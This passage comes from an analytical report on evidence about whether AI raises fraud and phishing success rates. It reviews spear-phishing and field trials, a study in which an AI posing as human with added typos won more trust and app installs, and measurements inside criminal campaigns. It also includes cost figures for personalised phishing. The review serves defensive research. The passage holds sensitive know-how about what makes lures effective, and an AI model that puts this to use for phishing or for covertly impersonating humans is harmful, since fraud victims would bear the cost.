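The experiment is also too small to rank the chatbots. Meta's AI got eight clicks from 91 emails, while OpenAI's got none from 33. By the rule of three, no clicks from 33 emails is compatible with a click rate of up to about 9%, which is the rate for Meta's emails. A Reuters report on the experiment, reprinted in Carrier Management (2025), also cautions against comparing the chatbots. The researchers tested only nine different emails, and all the clicks came from five of them.

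The gap between 11% here and 54% in the university experiment doesn't show that older people are harder to fool. The university volunteers received emails about their own work, while the older volunteers received a few shared templates. Heiding and Lermen also suspect that several emails within a few days put people on their guard.

### A week of conversation

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) covers scams in which a fraudster befriends or courts somebody online for weeks and then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues imitated the weeks of friendly conversation. They recruited 36 people, mainly from a university community. Four took part in a pilot and ten withdrew, which left 22.

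For seven days, each participant exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. The participants believed both partners were human, but one was an AI. The human partners came from the university and had six hours of training in scammers' methods. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app that stood in for a fake investment platform.

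Participants gave the AI a higher overall trust score than they gave the human partners (P = 0.007). They also complied with the AI's request more often (46% compared with 18%). With 22 participants, those percentages presumably represent ten people and four people. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 27–65% for the AI and 7–39% for the humans.

Gressel and colleagues describe the difference in compliance as significant but report no P value for it in the main text. Because each participant received both requests, an exact test counts only the people who agreed to just one of them. If all four people who installed the human partner's app also installed the AI's, six people complied only with the AI and P is 0.03. If one of the four refused the AI, P rises to 0.07, and if all four refused, it rises to 0.18.

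The human partners recommended a puzzle app and the AI recommended a productivity app, so some participants may have found one more useful. Swapping the apps for half the participants would have separated the effect of the partner from that of the app. The choice of human partners also matters, because real scammers have months of practice and often work under threat of violence.

The compliance rates also don't resemble a success rate per attempt. The analysis leaves out the ten people who withdrew, whereas a real target who stops replying counts as a failure. The researchers also asked participants to keep talking every day, but most strangers who receive an unexpected message never reply.

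#### What scam workers do

The same study provides better evidence about volume. Between 2022 and 2025, the team interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations, most of them trafficking survivors. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found targets and built relationships with them by text. Senior staff took over when it was time to ask for money.

All 34 insiders whom the team interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT daily, typically to translate, polish or draft messages. None said that AI ran whole relationships, and insiders said the main reason was that trafficked workers were still cheaper. Conversations in Squire's test cost only 1.5 cents each, but the buyers typically paid by the third turn, whereas these relationships last weeks or months.

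If AI became cheap enough to replace the 87%, the increase in volume would still depend on how many more victims the senior staff could handle.

### Donations in place of payments

Because researchers can't defraud people, they can ask for donations instead. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 18 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. Both tried to persuade people in text conversations to give to the charity Save the Children, and the canvassers held 1,020 of these conversations. The study measured how much of a £1 bonus each person donated.

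The AI raised the share donated by 21.3 percentage points compared with a control group. That was 14.7 points more than the canvassers achieved (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1), so the canvassers raised it by about 6.6 points. This result is much stronger evidence that AI can outperform professionals than any of the phishing experiments provides.

The AI's effect was about 3.2 times the canvassers', but this ratio compares increases in donations, not total donations. If the control group gave away 30% of the bonus, for example, people who talked to the AI would have given 51.3% and people who talked to a canvasser 36.6%, a ratio of only 1.4. For fraud, the ratio of increases may be the better guide, because nobody pays a fraudster who never contacts them.

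However, giving part of an unexpected £1 to a well-known charity is a much easier decision than sending savings to a stranger. The participants had also agreed to a conversation as part of a study. The experiment shows that AI can persuade people to give away real money, but not how many would give away a large sum.

#### Speed and parity

The same paper also gives an example of good evidence of parity. In separate experiments on political opinions, the AI beat elite debaters. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues then limited the AI to human length and speed and compared it with debaters who had received extra coaching. The difference was 0.0 points on a 100-point scale. Its 95% confidence interval, from −1.7 to 1.6, is 3.3 points wide, compared with about 52 points for the corresponding interval in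 the spear phishing experiment.

This suggests that an AI may lose some of its advantage when it has to pass as human. The agent in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* passed as human by sending short messages with added typing errors and delays, and it still won more trust than its human counterparts. Long, rapid replies therefore can't be the only source of AI's persuasiveness.

#### Opinions, trust and action

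Changing an opinion is also different from getting somebody to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured both in two experiments with 14,779 people. Participants said how much they supported a petition, and the researchers recorded whether they signed it. The versions of the AI that increased support most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in one experiment and 0.18 across eight in the other.

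With so few versions, a moderate correlation could still exist. But giving people information about the issue, which was among the best ways to change their opinions, was the worst way to get them to sign. It raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined several techniques.

Trust scores may be an equally poor proxy for payment. In the week-long conversation study, the evidence about trust is statistically stronger than the evidence about compliance, but compliance, which meant installing an app, is closer to what a scammer wants.

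### The ceiling on ratios

The success rates in these experiments are thousands of times higher than those in bulk fraud, which limits how large an uplift ratio can be. No success rate can exceed 100%, so the highest possible ratio is 1 divided by the rate without AI. At a baseline of 50%, a lure that fooled everybody would only double the number of victims. If the baseline is the human experts' 54%, the highest possible ratio is 1.85.

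At a high baseline, a large improvement can therefore show up as only a small ratio. Converting that ratio to a low baseline requires an assumption about what stays the same. The table uses three such assumptions to convert the rise from 3 to 14 clicks out of 26 in the spear phishing experiment to a fraud with a baseline success rate of 1 in 100,000.

| What stays the same | Victims per 100,000 attempts with AI |
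|---|---|
| Ratio of success rates | 4.7 |
| Ratio of the odds | 8.9 |
| Shift along a bell curve | About 150 |

The odds are successes divided by failures, and they rose from 3/23 to 14/12, or 8.9-fold. The last row assumes that people's susceptibility follows a bell curve and that a lure works on everyone above some threshold. A better lure lowers the threshold, here by 1.3 standard deviations. Far out in the tail, where hardly anybody falls for the original lure, the same shift multiplies the number of victims by about 150.

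All three assumptions fit the experiment's results equally well. The true ratio could also be close to 1, if the few people who fall for bulk fraud would fall for almost any lure and nobody else would pay. Telling these possibilities apart requires experiments with much lower success rates, and therefore many more people.

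## Large field trials in organisations

Many employers send their staff simulated phishing emails to train them and see who clicks. Researchers who join such a programme can test lures on thousands of people. The staff don't volunteer and usually can't opt out, so the results aren't limited to people who like taking part in studies. An email that is never opened counts as a failed attempt, as in real phishing.

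### Personalised emails at a German university

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* covered 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig. Stefan Czybik and colleagues searched the web for each person's email address and found public information about 4,010 of them. They used small language models, run on their own hardware, to summarise the search results and write emails to 3,310 of these people about topics close to their work, such as a conference or a possible collaboration. For another 100 people, a researcher with phishing experience wrote the emails by hand, spending five minutes on research and two minutes on writing for each.

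Everyone else received one of two generic emails. A person wrote one, which asked staff to reset their password for the university's file-sharing service. GPT-4o wrote the other, which invited them to take a survey about communication within the university. The researchers counted clicks on the link.

| Email | Sent | Delivered | Clicked | Published click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% |
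| Hand-written, personalised | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| AI, generic | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Hand-written, generic | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

The published 10.0% rate divides clicks by emails sent, while the other three published rates divide clicks by emails delivered. The AI's personalised emails had a click rate of 10.4% per email delivered.

The hand-written personalised emails did more than twice as well as the AI's, whereas Heiding and colleagues found no difference between AI and human experts. The AI emails may have done worse here because the models were small, since Czybik and colleagues got better profiles from ChatGPT in a brief test. They treat the hand-written emails' 24.2% as an upper bound for more advanced models, but one person wrote those emails in seven minutes each, so a better model could well exceed it.

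### What the near-tripling measures

The trial's best-known result is that personalisation almost triples the click rate, but accounts differ on the exact ratio. The January 2026 manuscript gives 2.74. *AI Goes Phishing*, the research institute BIFOLD's announcement before the conference, gives 2.4 in the text and "three times as effective" above it. The 2.4 matches 10.0% divided by 4.1%, which leaves out the AI's generic email. It is probably not a correction, because later accounts keep the higher figure. The abstract on the conference website still has "almost triples", and *Spear Phishing Just Got Automated, and Cheap* (2026), which the training company Phishing Tackle published after the conference, repeats the 2.74.

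The ratio of 2.74 compares all personalised emails with all generic ones, so it includes the 24 clicks on hand-written emails. Without them, it is 2.64.

A larger problem is that the two groups contained different kinds of people. The 3,731 employees without public information could receive only generic emails, and they may be less likely to click on anything, perhaps in part because some of their accounts are nearly unused. But the team also sent generic emails to 600 randomly chosen people who did have public information. Comparing these 600 with the people who received personalised emails isolates the effect of the email. The table gives click rates per email delivered.

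| Public information | AI, personalised | AI, generic | Hand-written, generic | Personalised ÷ all generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 12.7% | 7.6% | 3.3% | 2.3 |
| Medium | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| A lot | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% | 1.2 |
| All with public information | 10.4% | 6.8% | 4.9% | 1.8 |
| None | – | 3.2% | 4.0% | – |

Among comparable people, personalisation still had a substantial effect, raising clicks by 78% (a ratio of 1.8, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 2.5). The rest of the near-tripling, a 164% increase, comes from a difference between people, since those with public information clicked on 5.9% of the generic emails, compared with 3.6% for those without it.

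The ratios for the separate rows are much less certain, because each generic group had fewer than 100 people and between three and seven clicks. Even so, the low click rate among people with a lot of public information is striking, because the AI had the most information about them. Czybik and colleagues suggest that the AI paraphrased long profiles more heavily and lost the details that make an email convincing. However, the measured difference was slight. The typical email to these people contained 17% of the words in their profile, compared with 18% in the other two groups. Another possibility is that people with long public profiles receive so many unsolicited conference invitations that they have learned to ignore them.

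#### Delivery and the choice of generic email

Delivery rates also differed among the 600 randomly chosen people: 94% of the hand-written generic emails arrived, but only 88% of the AI's emails did. Dead addresses should have been about equally common in both groups, and chance would rarely produce such a gap, so the emails themselves or the way the team sent them may have affected delivery. Counting every email sent, rather than only those that arrived, raises the overall ratio from 2.6 to 3.0 and the ratio among comparable people from 1.8 to 1.9.

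The comparison also used only two generic lures. In 2024, the same university had tested its academic staff with a fake Outlook password reset and its other staff with a fake Webex one. Their click rates were 5.3% and 7.0%. With a baseline of 7.0%, the ratio for the AI's personalised emails would have been only 1.5. The earlier tests reached different mixtures of staff, so this comparison is inexact. But the new password email closely followed the old ones, and some staff may have recognised it. A generic lure they had never seen might have had a higher click rate.

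### The same email by an AI and a person

The Braunschweig trial mainly tested personalisation, whereas *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI writes a better email than a person given the same task. GPT-4 and a communications professional each wrote three emails that appeared to come from inside a large American university: a supervisor's request for information about professional development, an offer of glasses for a coming solar eclipse, and an offer of a remote job. Each of 9,129 employees received one of the six emails. The researchers recorded who clicked and who then entered data, such as a password, on the fake website.

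| Topic | Clicked, human email | Clicked, AI email | Entered data, human email | Entered data, AI email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's request | 21.7% | 21.3% | 10.6% | 11.1% |
| Eclipse glasses | 6.7% | 10.3% | 2.5% | 4.2% |
| Job offer | 4.5% | 4.8% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| All | 10.9% | 12.2% | 4.8% | 5.4% |

The AI's eclipse email got significantly more clicks and more data than the professional's. The differences for the other two topics could be due to chance on both outcomes. Across all three topics, the ratio was 1.11 for clicks and 1.13 for data entered. Both 95% confidence intervals lie inside the equivalence limits of 0.67 and 1.5 used earlier, which is good evidence that the AI and the professional were about equally effective for these six emails.

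The design made a close result more likely. The team edited the professional's emails to match the AI's in sender, subject, personalisation and urgency. The topics came from the university's security staff, who knew which lures had worked on employees before. The trial therefore compares the wording of similar emails and doesn't test whether an AI or a professional would come up with the better story, which may account for most of a skilled fraudster's advantage.

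The two trials allow several comparisons, and the answer depends on what the AI's email replaces.

| Comparison | Ratio of click rates | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI generic ÷ hand-written generic (Braunschweig) | 0.91 | 0.66–1.25 |
| AI ÷ communications professional (Bethany and colleagues) | 1.11 | 0.99–1.25 |
| AI personalised ÷ generic, comparable people (Braunschweig) | 1.78 | 1.2–2.5 |
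| AI personalised ÷ hand-written personalised (Braunschweig) | 0.43 | 0.30–0.62 |

The AI did about as well as a person at the same job, or worse. The gain came from sending personal emails to people who would otherwise have received generic ones. This counts as efficacy uplift if criminals without AI would have sent generic emails. That is realistic for mass fraud, because nobody can spend seven minutes on each of a million people. For an attack on a few executives, the hand-written email is the better baseline.

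Two larger trials also compared AI-written emails with traditional ones. *The Impact of Emerging Phishing Threats* (Weinz, Zannone and colleagues, 2025) studied AI-written emails and QR-code phishing with 36,699 participants in organisations of various sizes. According to a review by Czybik and colleagues, more than 30% of people clicked in some cases, particularly at smaller companies, and the AI-written emails sometimes did better than traditional phishing. The review also covers Nathan Sniegowski's 2025 master's thesis at Marquette University, which had 23,743 participants and found that emails from specially trained models often seemed more credible.

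As the review describes them, neither finding gives an uplift ratio. Even if AI and human emails were equally good on average, the AI emails would do better in some comparisons because some lures are better than others. Neither trial personalised its emails, so they can't confirm the 1.8-fold gain at Braunschweig.

### How much the lure matters

In the trial by Bethany and colleagues, an email's topic mattered far more than its writer. The supervisor's request got 4.6 times as many clicks per email as the job offer and about ten times as much data. An AI that helped a fraudster switch from the worst of these topics to the best would therefore provide much more uplift than one that rewrote any of the emails.

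This variation also makes the trial less informative than you would expect from its 9,129 participants. Each topic had an AI version and a human version, so the topic's appeal largely cancels out of the AI-to-human click ratio. But the ratio still varied between topics, at 0.98, 1.55 and 1.08. If these three topics are a sample of all the topics a criminal might use, the 95% confidence interval for the typical ratio runs from 0.65 to 2.1. Sending the same six emails to another 9,000 people would barely narrow this interval, because of the clustering described earlier.

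In the Braunschweig trial, the personalised group received more than 3,000 different emails, so no single lure could decide the result. But the trial used only two generic emails, and they differed in topic as well as writer, so it is impossible to tell whether the AI or the survey invitation was responsible for the AI email's click rate. If the generic email had matched the 21.5% click rate of the supervisor's request at the American university, the personalised emails would have been clicked half as often as the generic one.

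A lure's success depends partly on timing. Bethany and colleagues sent a questionnaire to the 463 people who had entered data, and 34 answered. Some of them had discussed professional development with their supervisor on the day the fake request arrived. An attacker who sends enough generic emails will reach some people at the right moment without knowing anything about them, as when a parcel scam reaches someone who is waiting for a parcel. Volume can therefore partly replace personalisation, and comparing click rates per email doesn't account for this.

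The wording of phishing emails may matter less than people assume. Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) tested 26 cues (details that might help people recognise a phishing email) on more than 50,000 Walmart employees. Overall, 7.2% clicked. Preliminary results from a follow-up survey suggest that clicking didn't differ between the five types of cue. This is weak evidence against the idea that AI helps phishers mainly by removing spelling mistakes, because it compares types of cue, not emails with and without cues.

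### From clicks to passwords

Large trials can measure submitted passwords as well as clicks. Fortra's *2025 Phishing Simulation Benchmark Report* covers 14 million recipients in more than 7,500 campaigns. According to Campus Technology's *Phishing Report Emphasizes Importance of Building a Security Culture* (2026), 5.42% clicked and 1.99% submitted a password. If everyone who submitted a password clicked first, about 37% of those who clicked also submitted one.

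The share of people who enter data after clicking varies between emails. At the American university, it was 50% for the supervisor's request, 39% for the eclipse glasses and 23% for the job offer. The AI's job offer got slightly more clicks than the professional's (73 compared with 68), but fewer people entered data (14 compared with 18). Those differences may be due to chance, but they show how an email that gets more clicks can produce fewer stolen passwords.

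Training companies have the largest datasets on this question. In the year to May 2026, the Norwegian-founded security company Pistachio sent 2,473,158 simulated attacks to staff at 1,288 organisations. The findings in Pistachio's *A Year of Phishing Behaviour in SMB and Mid-Market Organisations* come only from the 123,692 users at the 648 organisations with a full year of data. On their first test, 1.57% gave away their login details.

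Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Companies may be measuring phishing resilience the wrong way* that clicks fell by 27% and surrendered passwords by 41% between the six-month and twelve-month stages. Passwords surrendered per click therefore fell by about 19%, and a study that measured only clicks would have underestimated the improvement.

The company compared overlapping but different groups of users at each stage, and it sells the training that the results appear to support. Users at the six-month stage had received an average of 3.5 simulations, compared with 2.8 at the twelve-month stage, so they may have had more chances to click. But these problems don't obviously explain why password submissions fell more than clicks.

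Researchers can't measure AI's effect by comparing average click rates from before and after criminals began using it, because a change in the average may come from the tests rather than from the people tested or the criminals. In the same data, clicks rose during the first six months of the programme, when users also received more tests, many of them difficult. Pogorelec notes that repeated use of familiar templates can lower click rates, because employees learn to recognise them without getting better at spotting new attacks. None of these vendor figures compares AI-written lures with human-written ones.

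### The cost of a personal email

Czybik and colleagues spent about $120 to generate 4,010 personalised emails, or 3 cents each. Of this, $20 paid for web searches and the rest is the estimated cost of renting the computer for 50 hours. Each email took about 45 seconds to produce, compared with seven minutes by hand. The total leaves out the work of building the system and of reading every email before the trial. That check removed only four emails, so a criminal could probably skip it.

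At 3 cents per email, each click on an AI-written personalised email cost 29 cents. At the Russian wage used earlier, the seven minutes of work on each hand-written email cost 64 cents, or $2.63 per click. The AI-written emails therefore got nine times as many clicks for the same money, although people clicked on the hand-written ones more than twice as often.

Generic emails cost even less, at the $50 per million recipients quoted earlier, so personalising each email makes it 600 times as expensive. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often attempts succeed. At Braunschweig, personalising 1,000 emails cost about $30 and brought in about 45 more clicks than generic emails would have, or 66 cents per extra click. An attacker who wants access to that particular university might be willing to pay this.

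The calculation is much less favourable for bulk fraud. If the same ratio of 1.78 applied to a fraud with a success rate of 1 in 100,000, a million personalised emails would cost $30,000 and produce about 18 victims instead of 10. Personalisation would pay for itself only if each extra victim brought in nearly $3,900, or roughly $250 to $510 at the lower cost of 0.2 to 0.4 cents per email cited earlier. A fraudster with an unlimited supply of addresses could also send a larger number of generic emails instead. Personalisation makes more sense when addresses are scarce or filters stop bulk messages.

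### What the trials leave out

Employers agree to these trials on conditions that remove parts of a real attack. Both universities, for example, let the simulated emails bypass their spam filters. Over 60 days, the American university's systems detected 18,693 phishing attempts and missed 934, or about 1 in 20. If AI helped twice as many emails get through, the number of victims could double without any change in the click rates that the trial measured.

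In the German study, Czybik and colleagues did examine filtering separately, and the university's filter flagged only 1 of the 3,949 emails it was exposed to. That is worrying, but a few thousand emails give a filter little to learn from. They point out that the sender names would have been enough to recognise their campaign once somebody had noticed the pattern.

The staff also knew that phishing tests were likely. At Braunschweig, everyone received a notice at least a week beforehand, with training material and advice to delete suspicious emails. At the American university, employees were used to monthly tests and weekly scam warnings. BIFOLD argues that the true effect is probably larger because the participants had been warned and the models were simple. That is plausible for the click rate, but a warning could raise or lower the ratio. A warning that mainly helped people recognise familiar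 password resets would reduce clicks on generic emails more than on personalised ones, making the ratio too high. A trial that warned only half of each group would show the direction of the bias.

No money was at stake in either trial. About 1 in 20 of the American university's employees entered data, while the real attackers in the lateral phishing study described earlier typically took over one account per 542 colleagues. This 27-fold gap is a reason not to treat the trial's rates as estimates of what criminals achieve, although the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the real attackers used different lures, faced working filters and had to use what they stole.

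Even these trials are tiny compared with mass fraud. The four academic trials that tested AI-written emails had 77,312 participants in total. At a success rate of 1 in 100,000, one attempt on each participant would produce 0.8 victims on average. One attempt on each of Fortra's 14 million recipients would produce about 140. If a random half of those recipients had received AI-written lures, and employers could somehow record real losses, researchers could detect a doubling of the success rate.

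## Success rates measured inside live criminal campaigns

A few research teams have studied real campaigns instead of simulated ones, either from inside the criminals' systems or through the records of companies that criminals imitate or exploit. Most could see only some of the stages between contacting a target and succeeding, and the most complete measurement dates from 2008.

### Inside the Storm botnet

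A botnet is a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely. In the Storm botnet, "workers" sent the spam and "proxies" relayed orders to them from the criminals' servers. Any infected computer that others could reach over the internet could become a proxy. For *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) infected eight of their own machines and altered the orders that passed through them. The workers still sent Storm's spam to the people on Storm's lists, but the links now led to websites the researchers had built.

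The researchers did this with three campaigns. One advertised an online pharmacy that mainly sold drugs such as Viagra. The other two, a postcard campaign and an April Fool campaign, tried to get people to install Storm's malware by presenting it as a program for viewing a card or joke from a friend. The researchers' copy of the pharmacy worked normally until the visitor clicked "Checkout", and then showed an error message without asking for a name or card number. Their copy of the postcard site offered a harmless program that reported back once and closed.

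Kanich and colleagues argued that running their own proxies in the spam campaign strictly reduced harm. The same people would have received the same spam anyway, because worker bots that lose one proxy quickly switch to another. The researchers' proxies sent no spam themselves, and anyone who clicked reached a harmless site instead of a criminal one.

| Stage | Pharmacy | Postcard | April Fool |
|---|---|---|---|
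| Emails sent | 347,590,389 | 83,655,479 | 40,135,487 |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 21,100,000 | 10,100,000 |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 3,827 | 2,721 |
| Attempted purchases or program runs | 28 | 316 | 225 |
| Final success rate per email | 1 in 12.4 million | 1 in 265,000 | 1 in 178,000 |

(Another passage in the paper gives 38.7 million April Fool emails, which would make little difference.)

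Many of the accepted emails went to junk folders. In the researchers' test accounts, Gmail delivered about 7 in every 100,000 pharmacy emails to the inbox, and Hotmail delivered none. The visit count excludes crawlers, which are automated programs that security companies use to inspect suspicious links. Crawlers made 87% of the page requests to the pharmacy site, so including them would have greatly inflated the count.

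The 28 attempted purchases would have brought in $2,731.88 over 26 days. The researchers estimated that they intercepted about 1.5% of Storm's activity, so the whole pharmacy campaign would have earned around $7,000 a day. An IBM security expert had been widely quoted as claiming that Storm's spam made "millions and millions of dollars every day". At the commercial price of just under $80 per million emails, sending the pharmacy spam would have cost about ten times what it earned. Kanich and colleagues therefore suspected that Storm's operators ran the pharmacy campaign themselves and paid for little more than their own programmers.

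An attempted purchase is only a stand-in for a fraud loss, because these people wanted the product and the researchers couldn't tell whether the payments would have gone through.

### What 28 purchases can show

Even with nearly 350 million emails, the pharmacy rate is imprecise. A count of 28 has a 95% confidence interval of about 19 to 40, so the true rate could be anywhere from 1 in 19 million to 1 in 9 million.

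If Storm's operators had sent a second campaign of the same size with an email that doubled the success rate, a comparison of the two campaigns would have had about an 85% chance of detecting the increase. If the new email had raised the rate by 30%, the chance would have been about 18%. A typical result in that case would be 28 purchases in the first campaign and 36 in the second, and random variation alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time.

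Detecting the 30% rise reliably would take about 2.5 billion emails in each campaign, more than the researchers had access to. The criminals had enough, since the whole botnet sent about 23 billion pharmacy emails in those 26 days if the 1.5% estimate is right.

A statistically significant difference between the two campaigns still wouldn't prove that the better email caused it. Response rates varied between countries, with India, Pakistan and Bulgaria among the highest and the United States the lowest. Kanich and colleagues attribute most of this variation to the quality of spam filters and to how much people know about spam. A second campaign that went to more Indian and fewer American addresses could therefore get a higher response rate with the same email.

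### When clicks predict the final result

Per email sent, the postcard campaign got 1.5 times as many visits as the pharmacy campaign, but 47 times as many final successes. Almost all of the difference arose after the click, so a study that compared only clicks would have missed most of it. About 8.3% of the postcard site's visitors ran the program, while 0.27% of the pharmacy's visitors tried to buy something. Running a free program is a much smaller commitment than spending $100.

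Clicks were a far better guide to the difference between the postcard and April Fool campaigns. The April Fool campaign got 1.48 times as many visits and program runs per email. The researchers used much the same website for both campaigns, and 8.3% of visitors ran the program in each.

This is encouraging for studies that compare AI-written and human-written lures for the same scam, where everything after the click stays the same. But the evidence comes from only one pair of campaigns, and neither asked for money.

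### Counting from the phishing page

Later studies mostly start from the people who reached a phishing page, because the company that hosts the page, or the one it imitates, can often see them. Criminals had built some pages with Google Forms, a free tool for online questionnaires, so Google had a log of every view. Bursztein, Benko and colleagues sampled 100 of these pages from November 2012 for *Handcrafted Fraud and Extortion* (2014). On average, 13.7% of page views led to a submitted form, which the researchers assumed contained a real password. The rate ranged from 3% to 45% across the pages.

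The pages with the lowest success rates had only a form asking for a username and password. Better presentation may raise the rate substantially, although the pages may also have attracted different people. More than 99% of the email addresses that victims entered ended in .edu, so the results mainly apply to universities.

The study also shows that a stolen password does not always lead to a loss. When the researchers entered 200 fake passwords into phishing pages, criminals tried 20% of them within half an hour. Hijackers who got into a real account spent about three minutes assessing its value, and abandoned some accounts without exploiting them.

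*Phishing Success Rates and Google Phish* (garwarner, 2014), a blog post, counts at least 110 news articles mentioning the study and says the press "wildly misinterpreted" it. E-Commerce Times' *Phishers' Attacks Pay Off Nicely*, for example, applies the 3% to "the people targeted", although most people who receive a phishing email never open the page. If one million emails drew visits at the rate of Storm's pharmacy spam, about 30 people would reach the page and four would submit a password. Applying 13.7% to all the emails would instead give 137,000 passwords. The figure of four is only illustrative, because Kanich and colleagues warn strongly against using their rates in other contexts, and universities probably had weaker filters than the big email providers.

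#### From a visit to a fraudulent transaction

Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Sunrise to Sunset*, tracked whether visitors to phishing pages later had fraudulent transactions. Phishing pages often load images from the website they imitate, or send victims there afterwards, so the real company can see some of the visits. They worked with a major financial company for a year, from October 2018. If a visitor's browser still held an identifier from the company's real website, the company could match the visit to a customer account. Of the customers it identified this way, 7.42% later had a fraudulent transaction, on average about five days after the visit.

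The true rate could be higher than 7.42% because criminals may have used the stolen information at other companies. The researchers consider 7.42% a lower bound because they couldn't follow the other visitors. Leaving those visitors out makes the total number of victims too low, but not necessarily the rate, because they are missing from the denominator too. Some of the customers might have been defrauded anyway, so an estimate of what phishing caused would have to subtract the fraud rate among similar customers who never visited a phishing page.

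The largest 10% of attacks drew 89% of the identified visits, so the average success rate could change from one year to the next just because different campaigns happened to be large.

The same study did measure a change in the success of real attacks. Most web browsers warn users about a phishing page once security companies have detected it. Oest and colleagues compared victims who used these browsers with victims across all browsers, before and after detection. The attacks' relative effectiveness fell to 72% of its earlier level within an hour and to 44% within two, and it stayed below 10% after seven hours. A company with enough customers can therefore detect large changes in success rates, at least when it knows exactly when the change began, but criminals' use of AI has no such clear starting point.

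### More recent campaigns

Liu and colleagues traced giveaway scams that ran on YouTube from July 2023 to January 2024. Because cryptocurrency payments are public, the researchers could count successes without the criminals' records. They found 399 paying victims, or about 4 per 100,000 views.

This rate counts only the 638 payments made during a scam livestream or within eight hours of its end, out of 2,074 that reached the scammers' addresses. If all the others came from viewers too, the true rate would be about three times as high. The uncertainty from chance is only about 10% either way, so a larger sample would help much less than knowing where each payment came from.

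The rate per view is about 480 times the rate per email in Storm's pharmacy campaign. Liu and colleagues doubt that differences in measurement explain such a large gap, but those differences could explain most of it. A view means that somebody opened the livestream, whereas most of Storm's emails probably went unseen. If people saw 1 in 100 of the emails, the rate per email seen would be about 1 in 124,000, and the rate per view would be about five times that.

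#### Thirteen million clicks on scam texts

Magic Cat is a kit of fake websites that fraudsters rent for text-message scams. Gundersen, Husebye and colleagues (2026), journalists at the Norwegian broadcaster NRK, obtained seven months of data that fraudsters had collected from victims with the kit. The data contained 13.1 million records, one for each person who had clicked a link, and 959,000 card numbers. Removing numbers that failed a standard validity check or lacked a valid security code left 884,000 cards, or about one for every 15 people who clicked.

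heise online's *Phishing network around "Darcula" exposed for scam text messages*, which dates the data to between late 2023 and mid-2024, describes a similar ratio as the chance of a successful scam. But the fraudsters also wanted the code that activates a card in a phone's digital wallet, so that they could spend from it. Of about 19,000 Norwegians who gave card details, just over 2,000 also gave a code. If that share was typical, fraudsters got a card and a code from about 1 in 140 people who clicked. A bank that checked its own customers' cards found suspicious transactions on very many of them, so the losses were real, but the published figures don't give a rate.

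The number of text messages is unknown, because the fraudsters sent them from their own banks of phones. Some boasted of sending tens of thousands a day. If each of the roughly 600 users had sent 20,000 a day, they would have sent 2.5 billion texts and obtained one card per 2,900 texts. At 2,000 a day, they would have obtained one card per 290.

Newer figures for such kits have the same gap. Red Hot Cyber (2025) reports an estimate by the security company Mnemonic that criminals using a successor, Magic Mouse, steal at least 650,000 cards a month. That is about five times Magic Cat's monthly average, but the increase could come from more attempts, a higher success rate or both. Infosecurity Magazine's *Darcula Phishing as a Service Operation Snares 800,000+ Victims* mentions that the Magic Cat operation has added generative AI to write customised texts, but we can't tell from the total number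 of stolen cards whether those texts work better.

#### Rates that start at different stages

The rates from these campaigns range from 1 in 7 to 1 in 12.4 million, largely because the researchers started counting at different stages.

| Campaign | Period | Counted from | End point | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm pharmacy | 2008 | Emails sent | Attempted purchase | 1 in 12.4 million |
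| Google Forms pages | 2012 | Page views | Form submitted | 1 in 7 |
| Pages imitating a financial company | 2018–19 | Identified visitors | Fraudulent transaction | 1 in 13 |
| Giveaway livestreams | 2023–24 | Views | Payment | 1 in 26,000 |
| Magic Cat | 2023–24 | Clicks | Card details given | 1 in 15 |

Only the Storm figures and the lateral phishing study described earlier start from the messages sent. Filters, email habits and scams have changed so much since 2008 that Storm's rates are now mainly of historical interest. No published measurement from 2025 or 2026 follows a mass campaign from messages sent to money lost, and none of the studies in the table compares AI-written lures with human-written ones.

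### Why such studies are rare

Researchers need unusual access to measure success rates inside live campaigns. The Storm botnet's design happened to let outsiders insert themselves between the criminals and the infected computers they controlled. Bursztein and colleagues had Google's logs, some of which the company erases within weeks for privacy reasons. Oest and colleagues had a financial company's fraud records, but their agreement barred them from publishing some results, including the criminals' total profit.

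Criminals rarely publish their failures and may not have complete records themselves. With a rented kit such as Magic Cat, the stolen card details are on the kit's servers, while any record of sent messages is on hundreds of fraudsters' phones. Police who seized the servers would still not know how many messages were sent, so they couldn't calculate the success rate.

The law and research ethics also limit what researchers can observe. Kanich and colleagues stopped at the checkout page partly because collecting payment details would have raised legal and ethical problems. Their method can't measure losses because people who reach a harmless copy of a scam don't lose any money. Oest and colleagues could observe losses without causing them, but they also reported tens of thousands of visits to the company to protect its customers' accounts. Each fraud this prevented lowered the success rate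 they were measuring.

The argument that a study adds no harm is also open to dispute. Kanich and colleagues compared their actions with doing nothing, but a critic could compare them with other things the researchers could have done with their access, such as warning the people who clicked. The recipients did not agree to take part, and asking them would have revealed that the messages were spam.

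NRK's journalists used methods that most universities would probably not allow. They joined fraudsters' chat groups under false identities, spent four weeks on a course in fraud and, with their editor's permission, paid a suspected fraudster for a week's use of Magic Cat. The payment helped them see how the new version worked and made their cover more believable, but it also gave money to the people they were investigating.

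## Loss statistics, victim surveys and reports of AI use

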